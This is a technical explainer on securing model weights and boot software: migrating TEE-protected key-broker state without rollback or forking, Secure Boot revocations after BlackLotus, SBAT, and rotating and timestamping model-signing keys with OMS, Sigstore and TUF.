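The model will eventually have to leave the machines that the developer registered and inspected, because the bank may replace its processors, close a data centre or open a new one. The encrypted weight files are easy to copy, because the same data key decrypts them on any machine. The protected software's own saved state is harder to move, because a TEE normally ties that state to one processor.

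A server that only runs the model has little state to save, because it can start afresh on a new machine and request the data key from the key broker again. The broker has more to save. Suppose the bank has a disconnected site with its own WCM broker, which runs in a TEE. The broker's saved state includes the wrapping key, the number of the latest manifest and the list of servers whose access the developer has revoked. Whenever any of these changes, the broker seals a new version of the state and writes it to disk.

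### Why saved state doesn't travel

An Intel SGX processor derives an enclave's sealing key from a secret that no other processor has, so the same enclave on another machine gets a different key and can't open its old files (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, 2018).

The monotonic counter used to detect an old sealed file also stays on the original machine, because that machine's hardware and firmware maintain it. SGX offers each enclave up to 256 such counters. Each time the broker saves its state, it raises the counter by one and includes the new value in the file. When it restarts, it compares the value in the file with the counter and refuses the file if they differ.

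Suppose the broker has saved its state 41 times. State 38 dates from before the developer revoked server 17, and every later state lists that server as revoked. If an administrator puts state 38 back on the disk, the broker refuses it as long as the counter reads 41.

Software without such a check is exposed even if the TEE works perfectly. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, point out that a TEE guarantees data confidentiality and execution integrity, but not state continuity. They consider a program that adds random noise to the results of studies on sensitive data, such as health records, to protect information about individuals. An attacker who repeatedly returns the program to an earlier state can obtain the same result many times, each with different noise, and average the noise away.

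### Rollback and forking during a move

The bank could avoid the sealing problem by encrypting the broker's state with a key that moves with the state. If the counter doesn't move too, two attacks become possible.

In a *rollback* attack, the administrator restores an old state on the new machine. The broker's counter on that machine starts at 0 and rises by one each time the broker saves its state. The administrator makes the broker save 38 times, for instance by restarting it repeatedly, and then gives it state 38 from the old machine. The numbers match, so the broker accepts the file, and server 17 can get the data key again. Alder and colleagues describe a faster version in which the attacker has kept the first state and needs only one save on the new machine.

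*Forking* leaves the old and new copies running with different states. The old machine still has state 41 on its disk, and its counter still reads 41. After the move, the developer revokes server 23, and the new broker records this in state 42. The administrator then restarts the old broker from state 41, and it goes on approving server 23.

Permanently stopping the old copy is hard. Alder and colleagues discuss a migration design from 2017 that set a flag to freeze the old enclave. A restart clears the flag if it is only in memory, but a permanent flag prevents the enclave from ever moving back to that machine, because a legitimate return looks the same as a forking attack.

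### Carrying the counter across

Alder and colleagues add a small library to each enclave and run a separate *migration enclave* on every machine. The library encrypts the saved state with its own key instead of the processor's sealing key. When a move begins, the library stops the enclave and deletes its counters on the old machine. It sends its key and the last counter values to the local migration enclave only after SGX confirms the deletion. The migration enclaves on the two machines attest to each other and check that both machines belong to the same operator. The migration enclave on the new machine passes the data only to an enclave with the same measurement as the original.

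The new machine could create a counter and raise it 41 times, but hardware counters are slow. The library instead stores 41 as an offset and adds it to the new counter:

effective value = hardware counter + offset

| Machine and moment | Hardware counter | Offset | Effective value | State 38 | State 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, before the move | 41 | 0 | 41 | refused | accepted |
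| New machine without an offset, after 38 saves | 38 | none | 38 | accepted | refused |
| New machine with the offset, on arrival | 0 | 41 | 41 | refused | accepted |
| New machine with the offset, after the next save | 1 | 41 | 42 | refused | refused |
| Old machine, after the move | deleted | 0 | error | refused | refused |

The offset is stored in a sealed file on a disk that the administrator controls, so the administrator could also supply an old offset. Suppose the broker later returns to its first machine with an offset of 45, and the administrator supplies the file from its first stay, when the offset was 0. That file refers to the deleted counter. SGX never reuses a deleted counter's identity, so the library gets an error and the broker can detect that something is wrong. Deleting the old counter therefore protects the offset as well as preventing forking.

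The method adds little overhead. Over 1,000 migrations, it added an average of 0.47 seconds to each. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer than with SGX's own function, and reading one took no measurable extra time.

The library uses the same encryption key for every move, and a sealed copy stays on the old machine's disk. The approved software won't continue without the deleted counter, but if the bank sells or scraps the machine, someone who later extracts the processor's secrets could recover the key and read state saved on the new machine. The broker could avoid this by generating a new key after each move and re-encrypting its state, which is small.

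### When to shut down the old copy

Alder and colleagues disable the old copy before they send anything, so it can't restart even if the transfer fails. The migration enclave keeps the data until the transfer succeeds or the operator chooses another destination. If the old machine broke down during that time, the data might be lost.

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes TALOS, a later design that waits longer before ending the old copy of the program. The old machine suspends the program and sends its encrypted state. The new machine loads the program and records its layout in memory and the system calls (requests to the operating system) it makes while reloading the state. The new machine then combines this record with a random number from the old machine and sends back a short proof. The old machine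 ends its copy only if the proof matches what it expected.

If the launch fails, the original copy is still available. Unlike an ordinary attestation, the proof also covers what the program did after it was loaded. But the new machine marks its copy as active before the old machine has checked the proof, so both copies could run if the host blocked the proof and the old copy resumed. Vasileaidis and colleagues report that the whole migration takes about 550 milliseconds, although the averages they list for its three phases add up to about 807.

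Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, split the shutdown into a pause and a later destruction. Their toolkit, KEYFORT, is for cars and other devices with processors based on RISC-V, an open standard. On these devices, trusted firmware called the *security monitor* decides which enclaves may run. The monitors at both ends check that the old and new enclaves have the measurements that the operator specified, and they derive the transfer key from these measurements:

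*k* = *H*(*s*, *m*<sub>S</sub>, *m*<sub>D</sub>)

Here *H* is a hash function, *m*<sub>S</sub> and *m*<sub>D</sub> are the measurements of the source and destination enclaves, and *s* is a secret session key that the two monitors share. The source enclave encrypts its state with the key *k* and stops accepting requests. The destination enclave gets the same key from its own monitor and decrypts the state.

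Measurements aren't secret, so the secrecy of *k* depends on *s*. The measurements tie *k* to two particular programs. If the administrator had started an altered broker on the new machine, its monitor would reject the move, and a key computed from the altered measurement wouldn't decrypt the state anyway. The session key ties *k* to one attempt. Suppose a move fails on Monday after the old broker has exported state 41, and the broker then resumes work and saves state 42. The administrator can't use Monday's file in a second attempt on Tuesday, because Tuesday's key won't decrypt it.

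After the new enclave decrypts the state, its monitor tells the old monitor to destroy the old enclave. The new enclave accepts requests only once the old monitor has confirmed the destruction. If something fails before the old enclave is destroyed, that enclave resumes and the new monitor destroys its copy. If the confirmation is lost afterwards, neither copy runs. The old monitor can resend the confirmation a limited number of times and then raises an alarm. Wilde and colleagues considered destroying the old enclave only after the new one had reported success. The system could then recover by itself, but both copies might run briefly if messages were lost.

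For a key broker, KEYFORT seems right to risk having none running rather than two. If none is running, the bank's servers stop within 10 minutes 30 seconds, which is expensive but temporary. If two are running, a revoked server may get the data key from the older broker, and nobody can take the key back.

Recovery from such a failure may require restoring a backup, which looks like a rollback attack. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues note in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that earlier protections treat every rollback as malicious and so prevent operators from recovering after corruption or a configuration mistake. Their framework, Rebound, allows rollbacks that a policy authorizes. For the bank's broker, the policy could require signatures from the developer and the custodian, as a new manifest does. The developer would also have to repeat every revocation made since the backup,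 or server 17 would regain its access.

### Local counters and counter services

A counter inside the machine needs no network and survives a restart, but it is slow. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) report in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that incrementing an SGX counter took about 60 milliseconds, and a test program that simulated this delay completed only 12 operations per second. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increments per second, and *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) gives a maximum of 20.

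These counters also wear out. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data in the cloud, lists a limit of 1.05 million writes for SGX counters. If the bank's broker raised its counter at each of the 9,216 daily renewals, the counter would reach that limit in 114 days. It would outlast the server if the broker raised it only for new manifests and revocations.

A local counter is also lost with its machine. After a fire, the bank might still have a backup of the broker's state but be unable to tell whether it was the latest. In *ROTE*, by Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), several machines keep counters for one another. To make an enclave accept an old state, an attacker would have to reset all the participating machines to their initial state. *CRISP* reports that operations with four ROTE servers take 1 to about 15 milliseconds, compared with 60 to 250 milliseconds for SGX's own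 counters, and that ROTE has no limit on writes.

ROTE keeps its counters in the memory of a group of machines, which *Trust Management as a Service* describes as less robust than using hardware counters. A power cut that restarted the whole group might leave no record of the latest value. Spreading the machines over several sites reduces this risk, but each update then has to wait for messages between sites. The group can also become unreachable, and a broker that can't update its counter can't safely record a revocation.

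*Trust Management as a Service* describes a compromise called PALÆMON, in which one protected service records the latest version of many programs' files and uses a hardware counter only to protect its own records. In the paper's tests, counters stored in these protected files were about 100,000 times as fast as the hardware counter. *CRISP* avoids services like ROTE because their complexity hinders adoption, and instead uses a counter in a protected area of flash memory on a small USB device. KEYFORT uses the same kind of flash memory to keep its version records and counters safe across restarts.

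The developer doesn't always have this choice, because commercial TEEs rarely offer monotonic counters, according to Wilde and colleagues. A broker on current server processors will therefore probably need a separate device or a service. A service also simplifies moves. Alder and colleagues point out that an enclave using ROTE can leave its counters where they are and has to carry over only the keys that identify it to the group. But if every machine in the group is at the site the bank is closing, the group needs members elsewhere before the site shuts down.

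### Moving the model from site A to site B

Suppose the bank closes site A, with its 64 servers, and moves the 1 TB model to 64 new servers at site B. The custodian runs one broker outside both sites, so the broker's state doesn't have to move. If each site had its own broker, the old broker's state would have to be transferred to the new one as strictly as in KEYFORT.

The weights are better sent as ordinary encrypted files, while site A keeps serving, than through a migration protocol. Wilde and colleagues tested migration with KEYFORT on two small boards with a 311 Mbit/s connection. Moving a state of up to 16 kilobytes took at most 1.5 seconds and interrupted the service for less than 0.7 seconds. Moving one megabyte interrupted it for 3.7 seconds. The interruption grew in proportion to the size of the state, so moving a terabyte would interrupt the service for more than a month on these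 boards. The broker's records are small enough to move with such a protocol.

A cloud provider might instead offer to move each virtual machine while it runs, with the data key in its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP supports this, but Wilde and colleagues could not tell whether it prevents rollback, because there is too little public detail about how it verifies the transferred image. On the first EPYC generation, an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pose as the destination. The developer can avoid these risks by refusing live migration and starting new virtual machines at B.

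Two running copies of a broker are dangerous, but two running copies of the model are normal, since 64 servers already share the same weights. The sites can therefore overlap, and the bank doesn't need an interruption. The move has six steps:

1. **Copy the ciphertext.** The bank sends the encrypted files to B, which takes 800 seconds over a 10-gigabit line, and checks the developer's signature on them. Nobody at B can read them yet. Sending them over a network also avoids the risk of losing disks in transit.
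2. **Attest B.** The developer registers B's processors. Each server then requests a test key, as in the earlier firmware update, and must pass the broker's usual checks.
3. **Release a key wrapped for B.** The developer wraps the data key with a new wrapping key for B, and the custodian pins a manifest that accepts B's servers. They obtain the data key, decrypt the weights in 200 seconds and answer a few test requests.
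4. **Stop renewals at A.** The broker refuses all further requests from A's servers, both renewals and new releases. With a ten-minute interval, the last server stops within 10 minutes 30 seconds.
5. **Erase A's keys.** The bank and the custodian destroy A's wrapping key and every stored copy of the data key that A's servers could use.
6. **Record proof.** The custodian keeps evidence that each step succeeded.

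The order matters because some mistakes are permanent and others only interrupt the service.

| Steps in the wrong order | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Release the key before attesting B | Unapproved software at B may get the data key, with a full copy of the files beside it | None, if somebody has copied the weights |
| Stop renewals at A before B has the key | Neither site serves the model until B is ready | Let A's servers request the key again |
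| Erase A's keys before B works | The bank can't return to A if B fails | Wrap the data key for A again, if the developer still has a copy |
| Erase A's keys before A has stopped | A's servers still hold the data key in memory, so the record of the erasure is false | Stop the servers and repeat the erasure |

Stopping A too early risks a long outage. Copying and decrypting together take less than 17 minutes, but B's servers could fail attestation because of old firmware, and waiting for an update from the manufacturer could take days.

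Overlap also adds risk. Between steps 3 and 4, 128 servers can hold the data key instead of 64, and the staff of both sites have physical access to some of them. Site A may also be less well guarded once people start packing. The developer can limit this period by giving A's servers a final date in the manifest, after which the broker refuses them even if nobody has carried out step 4.

### Erasing the copy at site A

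After the move, A still has a terabyte of encrypted weights, and more copies may remain in backups or on disks that the bank replaced years ago. Finding and overwriting them all is difficult. *Cryptographic erasure* instead destroys every copy of the key, so that nobody can read the encrypted data, wherever it is.

The six steps alone don't achieve this, because B uses the same data key as A. A thief who stole the key from B three years later could decrypt a backup tape from A, even without copying the files at B.

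The developer therefore has to plan the erasure before step 1. It can encrypt the weights for B with a new data key, which adds 200 seconds to the preparation, and destroy the old data key after A has stopped. If a third site still uses the old key, that site has to switch keys first. If each site has its own data key from the beginning, the developer can close one site without affecting the others.

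The next step is to search for copies of the old key, which may be in the broker, in the developer's archive, in backups of either, or wrapped with another key that still exists. The inventory of long-term keys that Barker and Barker require shows where to look. A sealed copy on one of A's servers is especially hard to deal with, because the owner usually can't erase the secret from which the processor derives the sealing key. Deleting the sealed file may not be enough either, since a solid-state disk often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data intact for a while. This is another reason the serving software should never write the data key to disk.

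If the developer suspects that someone copied the data key before the move, it must also find and overwrite the encrypted files, and accept that it may have missed some.

As evidence for step 6, the custodian can keep the signed attestations for site B and the result of the signature check on the files. To show that site A has lost access, the custodian can have one of A's servers request the key, then record the refusal. This is stronger evidence than a log entry about the policy change because it tests what the broker does. The custodian should repeat the test after restoring the broker from a backup.

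Proof of destruction is weaker. A hardware module that held A's wrapping key may produce a signed record of the deletion, but the record covers only that module. A runtime in a TEE could attest that it had wiped the data key from its memory. This would show that the approved code ran, but someone could still have copied the key earlier. The developer has to rely on the bank's statement that the remaining disks and backups were destroyed, unless the developer sends someone to watch.

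## Withdrawing vulnerable boot software under Secure Boot

Each of the bank's new servers at site B starts by running a *boot loader*, a small program that loads the operating system. Whoever controls the boot loader can alter everything the machine loads after it. On a server without a TEE, this includes the program that decrypts the weights. A virtual machine inside a TEE usually has its own boot loader. The staff who approve manifests and firmware work on ordinary PCs, which an intruder could take over in the same way.

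*Secure Boot* is the check that most PCs and servers make on this early software. It is part of UEFI, the standard for firmware that runs before the operating system, and Microsoft first supported it in Windows 8. Windows machines made since then have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates. These machines have many owners, and nobody has a complete list of the machines, so withdrawing old software from them is much harder than updating 64 registered servers.

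### How the firmware decides what to run

The firmware stores an allow-list and a deny-list. Both lists can contain certificates, which cover every file signed with them, and hashes of single files. A boot loader runs only if the allow-list covers it and the deny-list doesn't. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key (KEK) can change both lists. Microsoft holds one, and the hardware manufacturer may hold others. The manufacturer typically also owns the platform key, which controls changes to the KEKs.

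The firmware makes this check offline, so a revocation takes effect only when it reaches the machine's own deny-list.

### BlackLotus and the old boot loader

In October 2022 a seller began advertising BlackLotus, a *bootkit* (malware that runs before the operating system), on hacking forums for $5,000. In March 2023 the security company ESET published the first analysis, *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit*, which confirmed that the malware worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot on, and that it could disable disk encryption and Windows' built-in antivirus program.

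BlackLotus used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix replaced the boot loader on each machine's disk, but the old boot loader still had a valid signature and Microsoft hadn't put it on the deny-list. Attackers brought their own copy of the old file, so updated machines were as exposed as those without the fix. AMD's first EPYC processors had the same weakness. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus, and the bank's administrators have both.

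Revoking the vulnerable files is possible but very disruptive. The seller exaggerated in claiming that nobody could do it because the flaw affected hundreds of boot loaders still in use. If a machine receives the revocation before the new boot loader, it rejects its old one and can't start. Recovery drives and installation disks made earlier also stop working, just when the owner may need them. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) also warns that some firmware fails when Windows tries to update the lists, and that certain VMware virtual machines don't start afterwards. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the revocation.

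Microsoft therefore made the protection optional at first. In May 2023 it released a version that owners had to enable by hand, and it simplified the steps that July. In April 2024 it gave up trying to list every vulnerable boot manager (its name for the Windows boot loader). It decided instead to revoke the 2011 certificate that covered all of them, after giving machines a boot manager signed under a 2023 certificate. The change has four steps, and Microsoft's software prevents owners from taking them in the wrong order:

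| State of the machine | Does an old boot manager start? | Does the new boot manager start? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Yes | No, the firmware doesn't know its certificate |
| 1. The 2023 certificate is on the allow-list | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The new boot manager is on the disk | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The 2011 certificate is on the deny-list | No | Yes |
| 4. The firmware holds a minimum version number | No | Yes, if its number is high enough |

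As in the GPU firmware update, the attack works as long as the machine accepts both versions, so the first two steps don't stop BlackLotus.

Microsoft says it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware, and it asks organizations to try the change on at least one device of each type. It has promised six months' notice before it makes the revocation compulsory. By the summer of 2026, more than three years after ESET's analysis, it had not announced a date. Until the revocation becomes compulsory, a machine still accepts the old files if its owner hasn't taken the third step.

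### Refusing 200 vulnerable files

Linux systems have a similar problem with more suppliers. Microsoft signs a small first boot loader called *shim* for each supplier. Shim contains the supplier's own certificate and uses it to check the next program, usually a larger boot loader called GRUB 2, so suppliers can release new versions of GRUB 2 without asking Microsoft to sign each one.

Suppose 20 suppliers have each released ten builds of GRUB with the same flaw, 200 files in all. To refuse them by hash, Microsoft has to add 200 entries to the deny-list. Each entry takes 48 bytes, 32 for the hash and 16 to identify who added it:

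200 × 48 = 9,600 bytes

Firmware typically has only about 32 kilobytes for the whole revocation list. In a case of similar size in 2020, according to shim's *SBAT.md*, a GRUB flaw called BootHole led to the revocation of 150 hashes and three certificates, which took up 10 kilobytes. With earlier revocations, the list could reach almost 15 kilobytes. A machine with a list that long would have room for the 200 files in the example, but not for another 200.

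After BootHole, shim's developers and Microsoft designed *Secure Boot Advanced Targeting* (SBAT), which blocks old versions by number. Each program contains a generation number, which works like a security version number and is protected by the program's signature. If the 200 files have generation 3 and the repaired builds have generation 4, a single change to the stored minimum, from "grub,3" to "grub,4", blocks all 200.

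| | Deny-list of hashes | Minimum generation number |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the 200 files | 9,600 more bytes | No more bytes |
| Refuse 200 later files with another flaw | 9,600 more bytes | No more bytes |
| A vulnerable build that nobody has listed | Starts | Doesn't start |
| An old build without the flaw | Starts | Doesn't start if its number is too low |
| A program without a generation number | Its hash can go on the list | Needs another method |

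The advantage in the third row probably matters more than the saving in space. A deny-list blocks only the old files that a search has found, and an attacker needs just one that the search missed.

A minimum also blocks harmless old builds. If one supplier made a mistake in its own version of GRUB, raising the general minimum would force the other 19 to release unnecessary new builds. SBAT therefore allows a second number for a single product. Suppose the supplier's repaired build has general number 4 and product number 2. An extra entry such as "grub.vendorc,2" takes 15 bytes and blocks only that supplier's faulty builds. When a later flaw requires raising the general minimum to 5, the extra entry can be removed from the list. The supplier must keep counting up from 2, however, because a machine with an older list might still check the product number.

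A supplier can also use product numbers to retire software that no longer gets security fixes. It asks for a minimum higher than the number in any build it has released, so that none of those builds will start.

### Where the minimum is stored and who can reset it

SBAT stores its minimum numbers in a firmware variable called *SbatLevel*. Software can change this variable only during startup, before the operating system takes over. An administrator logged in to Linux can read a copy of the numbers but can't lower them. Malware that has got past Secure Boot runs early enough to change such variables, so the minimum has to be in place before the attack. Shim also has built-in minimum numbers, which limit the damage if someone clears the variable.

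An attacker might try to replace the minimum numbers with an older signed set. SBAT prevents this by timestamping each update, so the firmware can require a new update to be later than the one it holds. A contributor to a GitHub discussion wondered whether giving the updates their own generation number would have been better.

Windows stores the minimum security version number from step 4 in firmware, alongside the deny-list. The boot manager checks its own number against this minimum and refuses to run if it is lower.

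Someone who can open the firmware's settings menu can remove either minimum. Switching off Secure Boot deletes SBAT's stored level, according to *Plugin*, part of the documentation for fwupd, a Linux tool that installs firmware updates. Microsoft's recovery procedure for Windows machines includes switching off Secure Boot and resetting its keys to the factory defaults, which undoes the revocation. Owners need this option when a machine won't start, but the bank's administrators could also use it to undo the revocation deliberately.

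Secure Boot therefore gives the developer less protection against the bank than it gives the bank against intruders. It also sends no evidence to a key broker, so the developer still needs an attestation that covers the boot loader. A reset would not help an administrator get around AMD's version-bound keys.

Raising a minimum can also lock people out. According to its documentation, fwupd should check that the boot loaders already on the disk meet new minimum numbers before installing them. The risk is greatest on a machine with two operating systems, where an update to one can raise the minimum above the number of the other's boot loader. Burmashev (2024) notes in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* that suppliers' updates that year stopped some of these machines from starting properly.

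### Boot loaders older than the check

SBAT depends on shim to enforce the minimum, and versions of shim before 15.3 don't check for one. In February 2026 ESET reported 11 such shims, all version 0.9 or older and signed by Microsoft. One came from Red Hat's Linux and another from software for Finland's school-leaving examinations. An attacker could copy one of them to almost any machine that accepted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' boot software, even if the owner had never used the product it came from.

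ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes how an old shim can start a version of GRUB that SBAT has revoked. Some of these shims trust fewer than ten other programs, and others nearly a hundred. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that several companies made their own versions of shim and never updated them when others found flaws in the original.

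Microsoft put the 11 hashes on the deny-list on June 9, 2026, almost four months after ESET's report. The entries need only 528 bytes, so a deny-list suited them. A fleet that adopts minimum version numbers still needs another way to refuse software from before the change. Windows has the same gap because its older boot managers don't check a version number. Revoking the 2011 certificate would close it.

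Nobody knows how many other old shims remain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*, the public record of shims submitted for signing goes back only to 2017.

### Rollback through the update system

BlackLotus prompted Alon Leviev, a researcher at SafeBreach Labs, to look for rollback weaknesses elsewhere in Windows. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, he presented *Windows Downdate*, a tool that took over the Windows Update process to install older versions of important system files. These included parts of the software that isolates Windows' most sensitive functions from the rest of the system. The machine then reported that it was fully updated, although Leviev said it was again exposed to thousands of old vulnerabilities.

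Leviev had told Microsoft about the problem that February. When he gave his talk, Microsoft published two advisories, CVE-2024-21302 and CVE-2024-38202, with steps to reduce the risk, but the full fixes weren't ready. SecurityWeek's *Windows Update Flaws Allow Undetectable Downgrade Attacks* reports that Microsoft was preparing to revoke the outdated files and had to test thoroughly because there were so many.

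Attackers have good reason to roll back an update system because it has permission to replace protected files. A developer shouldn't accept a server's own report that it is up to date, just as with AMD's original SEV.

### Replacing the 2011 certificates

While Microsoft was working on the BlackLotus revocation, the certificates on which Secure Boot relied were also approaching the end of their 15-year terms.

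| 2011 certificate | What it is for | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Updates to the allow-list and deny-list | June 24, 2026 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | Other companies' boot loaders and the firmware on plug-in cards | June 27, 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows boot loader | October 19, 2026 |

Microsoft issued replacement certificates in 2023. It split the second certificate in two, so a server can accept firmware from a plug-in card without accepting every Linux shim Microsoft signs. Microsoft began installing the new certificates in 2024, mostly through ordinary Windows updates. It planned to update most machines automatically, but large organizations could manage the change themselves. Some owners would first need new firmware from the manufacturer.

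ESET points out that Secure Boot ignores a certificate's end date when it checks a file, so machines keep accepting old boot loaders until somebody revokes them. This prevents millions of machines from failing to start on the day a certificate expires, but it also means that waiting for the 2011 certificates to expire would not have stopped BlackLotus or the old shims. A developer who replaces a model-signing key should find out whether servers enforce the old key's end date.

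According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the 2023 certificates still gets ordinary Windows updates, but not new boot managers or additions to the deny-list. If researchers find another vulnerable boot loader in 2027, only machines with the new KEK will be able to receive its hash and refuse the file. The rest, which have only the 2011 KEK, will go on accepting it, and their users will notice nothing unusual.

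The June deadlines passed without a general failure, but the certificate replacement was unfinished. In its update notes of July 14, Microsoft said it would keep installing the new certificates "in the coming months." Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that a "meaningful number" of devices had not been ready in June, but gives no figure. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* later reported that the third certificate's expiry on October 19 also did not stop machines from starting.

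Some of the machines that had not received the change had faulty firmware. Microsoft paused the change on models with known problems until manufacturers could supply a fix, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026). On some HP computers, an update meant to prepare for the change left the machine stuck at a disk-encryption screen, and the new certificates could fail to install.

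Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, and Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks* says that owners who still use it must join the Extended Security Updates programme to receive the new Secure Boot certificates. Some older machines also need firmware that their manufacturers may have stopped issuing, and their owners may have to replace them.

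It is safest for the bank to find such a server before the server holds any weights. The developer can require the 2023 certificates, and a deny-list that includes the 2011 Windows certificate, before it registers the server's processor. Before applying the revocation to servers already in use, the bank should update its recovery drives and test one server of each model, so that it isn't left with machines it can neither start nor repair.

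## Rotating the keys that sign model files

Microsoft had to plan replacements for its Secure Boot certificates because they had expiry dates. One of its other signing keys, created in 2016, was still valid in 2023, although NIST suggests replacing such keys after one to three years. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained that key and used it to forge login tokens and read other people's email.

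The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, explains why the key was still in use. Microsoft had meant to retire it in 2021. But the company replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped that year after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. It hadn't finished moving these accounts to automatic replacement, and it had no alert for keys that were too old.

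The intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board couldn't establish how or when the intruders had stolen the key. Microsoft first suggested that the key had left a protected system in a crash report, but later acknowledged that it had found no crash report containing the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break the key's algorithm.

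A thief with a developer's model-signing key could do longer-lasting damage, because servers may keep accepting a forged model signature for years. The thief could sign weights altered to make the model write code with security flaws, and the bank's servers would load those weights as genuine.

### What a model signature covers

A model consists of many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine new weights with an old configuration file, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, therefore recommends signing a single manifest that lists a hash of every file. This manifest only identifies the files, whereas a WCM manifest also sets the conditions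 for releasing a data key.

CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, from the Open Source Security Foundation. For a 1 TB model in 200 files, the signed manifest holds 200 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 6,400 bytes, plus the file names. Hashing the files takes 200 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, and less if several processors share the work. A server checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If it loads only some of the files, it needs to check only those.

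OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format. If the weights are encrypted, the developer can sign the encrypted files, the decrypted files, or both. A signature on the encrypted files lets the bank check a download without the data key, but the developer must sign them again whenever that key changes. A signature on the decrypted files stays valid when the data key changes, but only software inside the TEE can check it. CoSAI advises checking after the download and again just before loading the model, so it makes sense to sign both versions.

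CoSAI also advises signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before its release. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The developer can sign with a key that it keeps for years, in which case each server needs the matching public key or a certificate for it. The alternative is a short-lived certificate from a service such as Sigstore, which OMS also supports:

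1. The developer's release system logs in to an account and generates a new key pair.
2. Sigstore's certification authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and expires after ten minutes.
3. The release system signs the manifest and deletes the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

A thief who breaks in the next day finds no signing key to steal. The servers' policy names the account that may sign models, so it doesn't have to change with every new key. The log links its entries by hashes, so its operator can't alter an old entry without leaving evidence. The developer can watch the log for signatures made in its name. With a long-lived key, a thief could sign an altered model, give it only to the bank and leave no public trace.

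Short-lived certificates make the login account the main target. Anyone who can log in as the release system can get a valid certificate, and an attacker who can forge login tokens, as Storm-0558 did, might not need the password. A public log also reveals who signed something and when, which a developer may not want while a model is still secret. Such a developer can use OMS with its own certification authority.

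Neither method protects a model that somebody altered before the developer signed it. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself, so replacing the key would not have stopped them. CoSAI nevertheless cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys.

### Which signatures survive a stolen key

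Suppose the developer signs a model with a long-lived key on March 1. A thief copies the key on April 15, and the developer discovers the theft on June 1 and revokes the key. If servers reject everything signed with that key, they also reject the genuine model. If they accept any signature dated before April 15, the thief can sign an altered model in May and date it March 1.

A *trusted timestamp* solves this problem. A separate service signs a hash of the signature together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed by then. Some logs provide the same evidence.

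| Signature | Trusted timestamp | Should servers accept it after June 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's, made on March 1 | March 1 | Yes |
| Developer's, made on March 1 | none | Not until the developer signs the model again |
| Thief's, made on May 10 but dated March 1 | May 10 or none | No |
| Developer's, made on May 20 | May 20 | Not until the developer signs the model again |

The cut-off has to be the date of the theft, because the thief's signature of May 10 would pass if servers accepted everything from before June 1. If the developer doesn't know when the theft happened, as in the Storm-0558 case, it has to choose the earliest plausible date. That may be the day it created the key, in which case servers can't safely accept any old signature.

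Signing every model again takes little time. The developer should hash its own protected copy of each model, which takes 200 seconds per model, rather than reuse the hashes in an existing manifest, which might be forged. Getting the new public key to every server will probably take much longer.

Sigstore's signing certificates are valid for ten minutes. A server that loads a model two years later therefore needs the signature's timestamp to confirm that the developer signed the model within those ten minutes, even if nobody has stolen the signing key.

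### Why an older model still verifies

Suppose version 1 of the model reveals confidential training records when a user types a certain phrase, and version 2 fixes this. An intruder at the bank could put version 1 back. The developer signed version 1, so its hashes, signature and timestamp would all pass.

The servers need a signed statement of which models are current. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software, provides this through four signed files, each with its own keys, version number and expiry date. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the public keys its own service depends on.

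| TUF role | What its file contains | Example of how long it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many must sign | 1 year |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the approved model files | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current targets file | 1 week |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot file | 1 day |

Despite its name, the timestamp role doesn't prove when somebody signed a model. It tells servers which snapshot is the latest.

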